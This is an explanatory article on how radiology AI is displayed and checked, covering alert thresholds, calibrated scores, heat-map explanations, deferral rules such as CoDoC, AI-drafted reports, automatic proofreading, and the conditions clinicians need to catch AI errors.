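Even when a qualified person reads every scan, the display influences what that person notices and believes. Two hospitals could run the same model, but one might put a box and a score on every suspicious spot while the other shows nothing unless the model's confidence score is very high. Hospitals can test these display choices just as they test a model. Clinicians may rely on AI too much or too little, which Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call misuse and disuse in *Calibrating Reliance*. A useful test therefore includes scans on which the AI is wrong and reports readers' accuracy on them separately. Otherwise, average accuracy could rise while readers got worse at catching the AI's errors.

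### How many marks to show

The AI's threshold determines which spots it marks on the reader's screen. Lowering the threshold reveals more disease but also gives the reader more harmless spots to check.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of the size of the trade-off. It reports a test of a mammography AI combined with a radiologist's reading, at two settings. The test covered 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

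| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 72.6% | 91.8% | 301 | 2,086 |
| Less sensitive | 64.4% | 96.5% | 267 | 890 |

The more sensitive setting finds 34 more cancers but raises about 1,200 more false alarms, or 35 for each additional cancer. If a radiologist needs a minute to check each false alarm, that adds 35 minutes of reading per additional cancer. The minute is a guess, but it is close to the extra 69 seconds that radiologists in the PRAIM study spent on mammograms with an alert. Both settings applied to the joint decisions of AI and radiologist, so the ratio of false alarms to cancers could differ for marks from an AI alone.

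Vendors often state the number of false marks per image, which can make a product sound quieter than it is. A mammogram usually has four images, so at 0.2 false marks per image, a healthy woman's examination has 0.8 on average. If the marks fall at random, the share of healthy examinations with no mark at all is:

share without marks = e^(−0.8) = 45%

At a rate of 0.2 false marks per image, more than half of healthy women would have at least one false mark. Halving the rate to 0.1 would raise the share with no false marks to 67 percent. In practice, false marks tend to cluster in certain patients, so more examinations have none than these estimates suggest. Frequent false marks can still cause alert fatigue. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) cites research in which trust in automation fell quickly after errors and was hard to restore.

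With a high threshold, the danger is instead that readers will treat an unmarked scan as clear, as Taib's readers apparently did with many of the cancers the AI missed. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, concludes that a negative AI result alone should not rule out a significant finding.

### What the number beside a mark means

Many displays add a score. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* named a heat map and a confidence level for each finding as the most essential features. But a score of 80 out of 100 means an 80 percent chance of disease only if the score is calibrated, so that 80 percent of all scans scoring 80 show the disease.

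A score calibrated at one hospital can mislead at another. Suppose a developer calibrates a bleed detector on scans of which half show a bleed, so a score of 80 means the odds of a bleed are 4 to 1. At a hospital where 5 percent of scans show a bleed, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then gives odds of 4 to 19, so a scan that still scores 80 has only about a 17 percent chance of showing a bleed.

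Some scales don't express a probability. For an experiment with hospital clinicians, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025) set a separate cutoff for each disease so that their model labelled as many patients positive as actually had it. That share was 31 percent for pneumonia and 8 percent for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. They then rescaled the scores so that the cutoff always appeared as 50. Clinicians could easily see which side of the cutoff a patient was on, but a score of 60 could mean quite different chances of disease for COPD and pneumonia. A hospital with enough past cases could instead show how often its own scans with a given score turned out to show the disease.

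### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

An explanation is supposed to let the reader check the basis for the AI's output. It is usually a heat map, which colors the regions that raised the score most. Grad-CAM, a common method, calculates how strongly the score responds to each pattern the network has detected, then colors the places where the influential patterns occur. The map shows where these patterns are, but not what they represent. A highlighted area at the base of a lung could reflect pneumonia, fluid or the shadow of a monitoring wire.

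One radiologist in the interviews said that a heat map boosts confidence "because I can see what it saw". *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a 2024 review, found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven imaging studies, but greater trust helps only when the AI is right.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. The clinicians saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased model (McKnight's Senior Living). About half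 (226, according to The Hospitalist) also saw image-based explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0 percent, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and that gain could be chance. Yet some explanations were plainly odd. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions highlights on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 percent of participants were unaware that a model could be systematically biased, so many may not have known how to interpret such highlights. The investigators suggested that text might explain a model's decisions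 better than images.

A 2024 experiment compared two kinds of explanation among 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right six times and wrong twice. One group saw a box around the region the advice was based on. The other saw a typical example of the suggested disease, which the AI had supposedly matched to the patient's X-ray. When the advice was right, accuracy was 92.8 percent with boxes and 85.3 percent with examples. When it was wrong, accuracy was 23.6 percent with boxes and 26.1 percent with examples, a difference that could be due to chance.

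Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. The investigators interpreted this as reliance without verification. In a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, investigator Paul Yi urged developers to consider how each form of explanation might affect reliance. Boxes may still be the better choice with an AI that is usually right, because they added 7.5 points when the advice was correct and subtracted at most a few when it was wrong. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether either kind is better than none.

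The investigators varied the AI's displayed confidence at random between 65 and 94 percent. When the AI's advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI showed low confidence, while other physicians did so only if it showed high confidence. A hospital therefore can't assume that the display that works for its radiologists will also work for its emergency doctors.

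*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) is more encouraging. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with an AI that either did or didn't explain its output. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8 percent with explanations and 79.1 percent without. Both groups detected 90.4 percent of diseased cases, so the gain must have come from specificity, which would have risen from about 68 to 77 percent. Radiologists can use the AI's highlights to check its false alarms, but the AI doesn't highlight lesions it misses.

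Studies from 2026 add little evidence on whether readers catch errors. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without heat maps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and reading time fell by about a quarter. But readers usually do better and work faster on images they have already seen, and no group read them twice without heat maps. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten specialists staged lung cancer with a simulated AI. All three types of explanation made them more willing to adopt it, and they rated the explanations useful for confirming or challenging its recommendations, but neither rating shows that they caught more errors.

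### Withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong

If readers can't reliably recognize wrong advice, a system could try not to show it. In selective prediction, also called deferral, the software estimates the chance that it is right about each scan. If the estimate falls below a cutoff, the software withholds its output and leaves the decision to the reader.

Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 scans, and a deferral rule withholds 200 outputs, of which 60 are wrong and 140 right. Radiologists then see 800 outputs with 40 errors, so the error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent. But they also lose 140 correct outputs, and the remaining errors are the ones the software was most confident about. Radiologists may come to place more trust in the outputs they do see, which would make these errors harder to catch.

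A calibrated score is the simplest way to estimate how likely an AI's answer is to be right. If the AI puts the chance of a bleed at 55 percent, its answer is hardly better than a coin toss, but at 2 or 98 percent it should be right 98 percent of the time. Developers can also train several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. Five networks that all score a scan near 0.7 deserve more trust than five whose scores range from 0.3 to 0.95, even if the average is the same.

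Neither method is reliable on scans unlike any in the training data, because a network can give such a scan a very confident score, and several networks can make the same mistake. Some systems therefore measure how much a new scan differs from the training scans, usually by comparing features the network computes internally. Software trained on adults could then withhold its output on a child's head CT, whatever the score. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend defining in advance how a system handles uncertainty and inputs outside the validated conditions.

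Conformal prediction turns scores into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. The hospital first runs the model on scans with known diagnoses, say 999 head CTs, and records the probability the model gave to the wrong answer on each. It sorts these figures from lowest to highest and takes the 950th, because 950 is 95 percent of 999 + 1. If that figure is 70 percent, the software keeps every answer on a new scan that the model gives a probability of at least 30 percent (100 − 70). When the chance of a bleed is 73 percent, it keeps only "bleed", because "no bleed" has a probability of 27 percent. When the chance is 55 percent, it keeps both answers and withholds its output.

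As long as new scans resemble the 999, the answers the software keeps will include the right one at least 95 percent of the time. This is an average over all scans, so if 5 percent of them show a bleed, the software could wrongly exclude "bleed" on all of those scans and still meet the target. A separate limit for scans with bleeds would prevent this, but the hospital would need many such scans to set it.

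### CoDoC, a rule that learns when to defer

Developers can let a system learn when a clinician is likely to do better than the AI, instead of choosing a cutoff by hand. Dvijotham and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, built an early example called CoDoC. A second, much simpler model takes the AI's score and either accepts the AI's answer or sends the scan to be read in the usual way without AI. They trained it using only the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. The original AI stays unchanged, which helps when a vendor doesn't let hospitals modify it.

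For each range of scores, CoDoC uses past cases to estimate what would change if a clinician decided instead of the AI:

benefit of deferring = λ × (change in sensitivity) + (1 − λ) × (change in specificity)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of finding disease relative to avoiding false alarms. CoDoC defers to a radiologist if the benefit is positive. For example, a range of scores just above the threshold, where the AI would recall every woman, might contain 2 percent of all women with cancer and 3 percent of all women without. Radiologists would miss 30 percent of those cancers and correctly clear 80 percent of the healthy women. Deferring would lower sensitivity by 0.6 points but raise specificity by 2.4 points, so with λ at 0.5 CoDoC would defer. At the top of the scale, where nearly every woman has cancer, the benefit of deferring would be negative.

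Dvijotham and colleagues trained this rule on a set with only 243 cancers, which left many cutoffs that fitted the data equally well. They smoothed the estimates to keep the rule from following chance patterns. Double reading, the usual British practice, had 67.6 percent sensitivity and 96.1 percent specificity on its own. When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it reached 71.0 percent sensitivity and 95.1 percent specificity at one setting, and 68.3 and 96.9 percent at another. But for two of the five commercial products tested on chest X-rays for tuberculosis, no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have significantly improved results.

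Learned rules may also have to defer very often. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* includes a test on medical records rather than images. The model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 0.70 to 0.82, but only when the algorithms deferred 49 to 54 percent of patients to human experts. A hospital that bought AI to save time might not accept so many deferrals.

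CoDoC lets the AI decide alone whenever it doesn't defer to a clinician, so its results apply to dividing cases between AI and clinicians, not to showing a radiologist only some of the AI's outputs. The results also come from old records, in a setting that Google DeepMind (2023) described as hypothetical. Wherever the AI defers, simulations of this kind use the decision a clinician once made without AI. They therefore assume that a clinician who is told "the model defers to you" decides exactly as if no AI existed.

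### What clinicians did when the AI deferred

In their 2025 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. They used 45 cases of acute respiratory failure based on real patients. For each patient, the AI made separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, 135 in all. The clinicians reviewed the history, test results and chest X-ray, then chose treatments.

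Each clinician handled three cases without AI, then six with it. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the deferral message in place of predictions likely to do harm. Before continuing, the second group had to confirm that a deferral does not indicate whether the patient has the disease. The investigators used the known diagnoses to choose the 28 predictions to withhold, which had an average accuracy of 10 percent. The table shows how clinicians treated the conditions those predictions referred to.

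| | No AI | Wrong AI shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False-positive rate (unneeded treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False-negative rate (missing treatment) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 points. Withholding them recovered 5 of those points, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Unneeded treatment fell almost to the rate without AI, but clinicians still missed more of the treatments that patients needed. Of every 100 needed treatments, they omitted 31 without AI and 42 when the AI deferred, about as many as when it showed a wrong prediction. The assumption behind the simulations therefore did not hold for missed treatment, which may be the more dangerous type of error in these patients.

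The evidence is less clear for diagnosis, the main outcome Jabbour and colleagues registered in advance. Diagnostic accuracy was 63 percent without AI, 53 percent with wrong predictions and 62 percent with deferral. The false-negative rate rose from 39 percent without AI to 46 percent with deferral, which could be chance, while the false-positive rate fell from 28 to 21 percent. Clinicians seem to have been more reluctant to diagnose a disease when the AI deferred. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice could also have affected the comparison.

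Deferral may still have been the best of the three arrangements on average. On the other 107 predictions, which both groups saw, treatment accuracy was 76 percent without AI, 81 percent in the group that saw everything and 83 percent in the deferral group. Combining both sets of predictions, weighted by their number, gives overall accuracy of about 73, 75 and 77 percent. These rough estimates depend on a deferral rule that no hospital could have, because the investigators already knew the correct answers. A real rule would let some wrong predictions through and withhold many more correct ones.

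The participants were also not radiologists writing reports. They worked mostly in hospital medicine, decided on treatment as well as diagnosis, and took part through an online survey. A radiologist who has searched a chest X-ray independently might be less affected by a deferral, but this experiment cannot confirm that.

### Making a deferral hard to mistake for a negative result

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why clinicians missed more disease. They may have taken a deferral to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the withheld ones. Both could happen in radiology. Suppose a patient has a cough, and a chest X-ray product scores pneumonia at 85 and defers on lung nodules. The radiologist now has a ready explanation for the cough, and nothing on the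 screen draws attention to a possible nodule.

A blank space would probably be even easier to misread. An explicit message, such as "Nodules not assessed, check both lungs", might work better than "the model defers to you". The reporting software could also require the radiologist to record an answer for each finding the AI withheld before signing. Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording, so a hospital should test its message on its own radiologists, using scans with and without the disease.

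Familiarity may help too. Among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, the rate of missing treatment was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI. Among those who had used them, it was 2 points higher. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the group with experience of the tools was older and included more physicians.

Once the system is in use, the hospital should count how often the software defers, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin list among the indicators to monitor. A sudden increase could mean that a new scanner produces images the software doesn't recognize. The hospital should also break the count down by patient group. If the software often defers on patients with implants, for example, it gives radiologists little help with those patients, and their disease may be more likely to be missed.

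## Reports drafted by AI and how to check them

When software withholds an output, the display can show that something is missing. A report drafted by AI rarely has a visible gap, because it describes every organ in complete sentences. The radiologist corrects this draft instead of writing the description. The task is familiar because in most departments residents write preliminary reports and senior radiologists revise them, according to *RadCLARE*, a paper on software that finds errors in reports.

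AI drafts are already common in some places. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* states that the company's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by 22 October 2026, all under a research protocol in one large group of American practices. Hospitals in the European Union can buy a product that drafts CT reports of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. Its maker, a2z Radiology AI (2026), states that the product detects 182 findings and that the FDA has not cleared it for the United States.

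### Why an omission is hard to notice

A false mark from detection software gives the radiologist a specific spot to check and reject, but a finding missing from an AI-drafted report does not. Suppose a chest CT shows a 9 mm nodule in the right lung and the drafting software misses it. The draft will contain the sentence "The lungs are clear", which also appears in thousands of correct reports, so the radiologist can't spot the error by reading the text. The radiologist will find the nodule only by searching the images as if there were no draft.

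Many radiologists already start from a template filled with normal statements, and when an AI draft omits a finding, it leaves the same text that the template would have contained. But radiologists know that the template has not been checked against the patient's scan, whereas the draft comes from software that has analysed the images, so its normal statements seem informative. Fluent wording may add to this effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

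### The errors a draft can contain

The examples in this table are invented. The last column concerns software that reads only the report and the patient's record, without the images.

| Error | Text in the draft | What is true | Could a text check find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | "Small left pleural effusion" | There is no fluid around the lung | No |
| Omission | "The lungs are clear" | The right lung has a 9 mm nodule | No |
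| Wrong side | "Right pneumothorax" | The collapsed lung is the left one | Only if other text names the left |
| Wrong comparison | "Unchanged since March" | The nodule has grown, or the patient had no scan in March | Only if there was no scan in March |
| Overstated certainty | "Pneumonia in the left lower lobe" | A faint shadow there has several possible causes | Rarely |

Some of these errors follow from how the models are trained. Developers train them on images paired with old reports, so the models learn both what disease looks like and what radiologists usually write. Most chest X-rays show no pneumothorax, so a model that always writes "No pneumothorax" will usually be right without using the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) documents this weakness. Old reports also often contain phrases such as "unchanged from the previous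 scan", which a model can reproduce even when it had no previous scan to compare.

Drafts can also contradict themselves. A radiologist who reviewed 20 drafts for *MAIRA-2* (2024), a paper on a chest X-ray model, found two that described the bones as intact and then mentioned a degenerating spine or bones that had lost mineral. Other sentences were too specific, such as one reporting that the gallbladder had been removed when the image showed only surgical clips in the abdomen.

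### How often drafts are wrong

The best AI drafts of chest X-ray reports are now almost as accurate as radiologists' own reports. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists rated each report, and 97.4 percent of the AI's sentences were free of errors, compared with 97.7 percent of sentences written by radiologists. A sentence counted as having an error even if the error had no clinical importance.

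A patient receives a whole report, though, and the chance of an error grows with its length. If errors fall independently and each sentence has a 2.6 percent chance of containing one, then for a report of *n* sentences:

share of reports with an error = 1 − 0.974^*n*

For five sentences this gives 12.3 percent, which is also the share of AI reports in which the raters found a wrong sentence (the share for radiologists' reports was 11.0 percent). A CT report can easily run to 20 sentences. At the same rate per sentence, 41 percent of the CT drafts would contain at least one error, as would 37 percent of radiologists' own reports. The real rate on CT could be higher or lower, but a vendor's accuracy per sentence will always be higher than its accuracy per report. In the MAIRA-2 review, the radiologist left 123 of 135 phrases unchanged, but only 6 of the 20 reports.

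Counting the wrong sentences in a draft doesn't capture the findings it leaves out. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study that rated unedited AI drafts for both kinds of error. Raters found missed findings in 18.5 percent of evaluations of AI reports and 17.8 percent of evaluations of radiologists' reports. They found false findings in 11.3 and 9.7 percent, respectively.

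In the 2025 chest X-ray study, both the model and the radiologists did worse on images with many lines and tubes, so radiologists may be least reliable at checking the drafts that most need it. Their similar averages would be reassuring if the model and the radiologists made their mistakes on different scans.

### What happens when radiologists edit drafts

An investigator could test how well editing works by planting errors in drafts and counting how many remain in the signed reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came close to this. One qualified radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CTs, starting either from a normal template or from a simulated AI draft. The investigators had GPT-4, a language model, write the drafts from the original reports and insert one to three errors, including false findings and omissions, into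 half of them.

The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 seconds with the AI draft. An independent radiologist counted clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found a mean of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 without. The totals were only about 8 errors with drafts and 11 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Acosta and colleagues did not report how many planted errors survived, but their totals give a rough limit. About 15 of the 30 reports that began as drafts must have contained planted errors, so there were at least 15 errors. If all of them were clinically significant, at most 8 could have survived, so the readers must have removed nearly half or more. This is a weak limit from a very small study. Four of the seven investigators also worked part-time for a2z, a company that now sells a drafting product.

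Clinicians in the Kenyan primary-care clinics stopped fewer than half of a language model's harmful recommendations. Giving treatment advice differs from describing a scan, so radiologists editing drafts could do better or worse.

Larger studies have compared the finished reports without planting errors. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a prospective study, two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray separately, one by editing an AI draft and the other without it. Reports that began as AI drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 compared with 4.12) and agreed slightly better with the reviewers' reading of the images. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital issued it. That review is important because the average quality score can rise even when a few reports contain dangerous errors.

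Drafts may also help radiologists detect more abnormalities. A study covered in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* found that preliminary AI reports cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity for a widened mediastinum, a possible sign of a torn aorta, rose from 84.3 to 90.8 percent. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

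In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study in routine practice, AI drafts cut the median time to report a chest X-ray from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays it fell to 12 seconds. Some of this saving comes from less typing and dictation, which is not a concern. But when the AI misses the only abnormality on a scan, the draft reads as normal, and radiologists are likely to sign normal drafts fastest. A hospital that introduces drafts should therefore separately track how long its radiologists spend on drafts without findings.

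### The evaluation of First Read

Aidoc's drafting product, First Read, is still investigational. Aidoc (2026) lists errors, inconsistencies and automation bias among the known risks of generative AI in reporting. At the end of November 2026, the company released preliminary results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reproduces them. Subspecialist radiologists reviewed the signed reports without knowing which ones had begun as First Read drafts. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, a common American system in which one radiologist scores how far they agree with another's report.

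| | CT with First Read | CT without | Chest X-ray with First Read | Chest X-ray without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc describes these as reductions of 45 percent for CT and 31 percent for X-rays. In absolute terms, there were 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans and 15 fewer per 1,000 X-rays. If the software caused these reductions, the benefit is substantial, and much larger than the drafts' speed alone would provide.

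Whether First Read caused the lower discrepancy rate depends on which scans were read with it and by whom. If radiologists used it more on straightforward scans, or if the better radiologists adopted it first, the rate would have been lower even if the drafts did nothing. Blinding the reviewers does not remove this bias. Peer review also measures agreement, so a report that misses a finding counts as correct if the reviewer misses it too. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), every reader called one emergency X-ray normal, but a CT showed faint changes in both lungs that suggested pneumonia. Since Aidoc makes First Read and announced the results itself, an independent trial that assigns scans at random would be much more convincing.

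Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes an even larger internal study, in which the company ran its models on 237,905 exams that radiologists had already reported without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the exams on which the AI, the original report or both had recorded a finding. The models identified about 40 percent more confirmed findings on average, including 46.5 percent more cases of pneumothorax on chest X-rays.

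That measure counts the cases the AI added but not the ones it left out. Suppose radiologists had reported 100 cases of pneumothorax and the AI found 46 others. The increase would be 46 percent whether the AI had also found all of the first 100 or only 50 of them. The cases left out matter just as much to a radiologist who edits the draft, because the draft could lead them to miss those cases too. Mosaic adds that clinically significant errors were no more common in its drafts than in the original reports. But the panels had no reason to look at exams where neither report mentioned a finding, so the study can't show how much disease both reports missed.

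### Looking at the images before the draft

The simplest protection is to hide the draft until the radiologist has searched the scan. Software can enforce this by showing the draft only after the radiologist has scrolled through every image or recorded a short conclusion. Scrolling shows only that the images were on the screen. A recorded conclusion is better because the software can compare it with the draft and flag any differences, much as the safety net in the German screening study did.

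None of the editing studies tested this order, in which the radiologist reads the images before the draft. In mammography, forming an opinion first did little to protect Pesapane's readers from wrong categories, but it may better help radiologists notice findings that a draft omits. It will also take up some of the time that drafts save. The case for reading the images first is strongest where a missed finding could kill within hours, as with head CTs in an emergency department.

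In another arrangement, the radiologist supplies the findings and the AI only writes them up. Mosaic's reporting software works this way when it is not drafting from images. Radiologists dictate what they see in any order, and the software places each finding in the right section and drafts the conclusion. It can still garble a finding or overstate it in the conclusion, but the radiologist has to look at the scan before the software can draft anything. Hospitals should separate the two kinds of "AI-assisted report" when they compare error rates, because only drafts from images show the radiologist the AI's interpretation of the scan.

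### Marking sentences and linking them to the image

The display can show which sentences of the draft the radiologist has confirmed. Each sentence might start out grey and turn black when the radiologist accepts or edits it, and the radiologist could sign the report only once every sentence was confirmed. In the experiment by Acosta and colleagues, the screen highlighted only abnormal findings, whether or not they were correct. This helps radiologists catch invented findings, but it draws their attention away from sentences that report normal findings, where the AI may have missed an abnormality.

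People who must click "accept" on every sentence will soon do it without looking, because most sentences are correct. At the error rate in the 2025 chest X-ray study, about one sentence in 38 would be wrong, often in a trivial way. Requiring confirmation only for a few normal statements that would be dangerous if false, such as "No pneumothorax" or "No bleeding", would probably work better. This would need testing, ideally with drafts that deliberately omit findings.

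Radiologists can check a drafted report more quickly when each sentence is linked to a region of the image. MAIRA-2 does this for chest X-rays by giving each finding a box that shows its location. The radiologist can then spot an invented nodule, because its box covers healthy lung, or a finding reported on the wrong side, because its box is on the opposite side from the one named in the text. To check a comparison with an earlier scan, the radiologist would also need a link to the same place on that scan.

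A link between a sentence and a box on the image is like a heat map in that it shows a location but not what the shadow there means. If the draft omits a finding, there is no sentence or box for it, and a box can't prove that something is absent. The radiologist who reviewed the MAIRA-2 drafts compared them to the work of a junior or mid-level resident and thought a more senior radiologist should check them before anyone signed them.

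### Automatic proofreading

Proofreading software checks the report after the radiologist has edited it and before they sign it. Simple rules can catch some errors. If the findings section describes a mass in the left kidney and the conclusion puts it in the right, the software prompts the radiologist to confirm the side. It can also flag a mention of a prostate when the patient is recorded as female, or a comparison with an earlier scan that is not on record. Language models can catch errors that rules miss, such as a finding described as possible earlier in the report but as definite in the conclusion.

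The largest test of such a model used 95,582 past reports of X-ray, CT and MRI scans. Human annotators had identified an internal text error in 4.6 percent of them. *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the results from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The language model Qwen3 had a sensitivity of 0.99, a specificity of 0.99 and an F1 score of 0.94. The sensitivity and F1 score imply that about nine in ten flags were right. Across all 95,582 reports, that means roughly 4,350 correct flags, 500 false ones and fewer than 50 missed errors. Most radiologists would accept one false alarm in about every 190 reports.

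On a separate set of difficult reports, Qwen3 identified the exact type of 96 percent of the errors, while radiologists with three to ten years of experience identified 45 to 67 percent. Qwen3 took about 6 seconds per report, and the radiologists took about a minute. The radiologists' low scores matter for the main result because people also decided which of the 95,582 reports contained errors. If these annotators overlooked some errors, the model's true sensitivity would be uncertain. At a second hospital, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.94, which is high but clearly lower than in the main result.

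Two smaller studies support the same conclusion. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes an experiment in which investigators inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports, and GPT-4 found them about as well as radiologists did. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model checked 638 reports for text in the wrong section, anatomy that didn't match the patient's sex, and urgent findings with no record that anyone had told the treating doctor. Independent radiologists evaluated the system on only 45 of these reports.

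All of this software checks text only against other text, so, as Yesil points out, it would pass a coherent report that completely misreads the scan. This makes it less useful for AI drafts in particular, because their omissions and invented findings usually leave the rest of the text consistent. Even a proofreader with 99 percent sensitivity could miss almost all of the errors that matter most in these drafts.

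The next step is to check the report against the image. A second model could score the X-ray for common diseases, and the software could flag any report that contradicts a high score. But *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* warns that a model given two inputs does not necessarily use both, so a checker might still rely on the text alone. The second model also needs to make different mistakes from the one that drafted the report. If developers trained both on the same public collection of chest X-rays, they may well miss the same rare findings.

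Automatic checks also have to cover software that writes in the patient record without a radiologist editing each sentence. In a simulation at the Charité hospital in Berlin, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*) had six language models write summaries, tumor board drafts and follow-up entries from invented patient records. At least one high-severity error occurred in 19.4 percent of attempts when the software had only basic access limits, and in 13.2 percent when rules and a second language model checked each entry first. Most of the entries these checks blocked would not have caused an error.

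The FDA is paying for a much larger test of using language models to assess drafts. Cognita Imaging, the Mosaic subsidiary that develops its drafting models, has an 18-month, $1.29 million contract to use several language models to assess reports from about a million exams, with radiologists reviewing the clinically important disagreements. A test of this size could reveal rare failures that a study of a few hundred exams would miss. But if the models compare an AI draft only with the radiologist's report, a tumor missing from both will count as agreement.

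## Training, workload and the reviewer's skill

Proofreading software can catch contradictions in a report, but a person still has to search the images for disease that the AI missed. Hospitals often call this keeping a "human in the loop". Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that the phrase offers symbolic reassurance more than real protection, partly because clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning AI outputs. How far this applies to radiology depends on what radiologists know about the software, how much time they have, and what they can do when they disagree with it.

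### What a reader needs to catch an error

A 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen sets out four conditions for meaningful oversight. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. Sebin and Karaman Sebin call the second condition "cognitive space", which covers attention as well as time. According to *Beyond Automation*, EU law also requires hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk AI to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

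Radiologists have more authority than many other users of AI, because they decide what goes in the signed report. But Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI may have to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem safer. Radiologists also rarely control the software's threshold, when it is updated or how many scans are on their list. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* warns that putting clinicians in the loop can make them responsible without giving them matching control.

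To decide how much to trust the software when it doesn't flag a possible thin bleed, the reviewer needs to know how often it misses thin bleeds on that hospital's scanners. The hospital has this figure only if someone has counted the misses.

Readers can intervene if the workflow shows them every scan before treatment starts, but not if a ward team has already acted on an alert or if they never see the scan because the AI cleared it. Time and attention are probably the hardest conditions to secure, because checking one scan leaves less time for the next.

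### Workload and the time AI saves

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) lists fatigue, rapid reading, distractions and interruptions as reasons why radiologists fail to notice visible disease. It draws on earlier reviews and does not estimate how much each factor raises the error rate. AI can add to the interruptions, since every triage alert is one. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the alerts were repeated, and endoscopists responded less to an AI's prompts over successive procedures.

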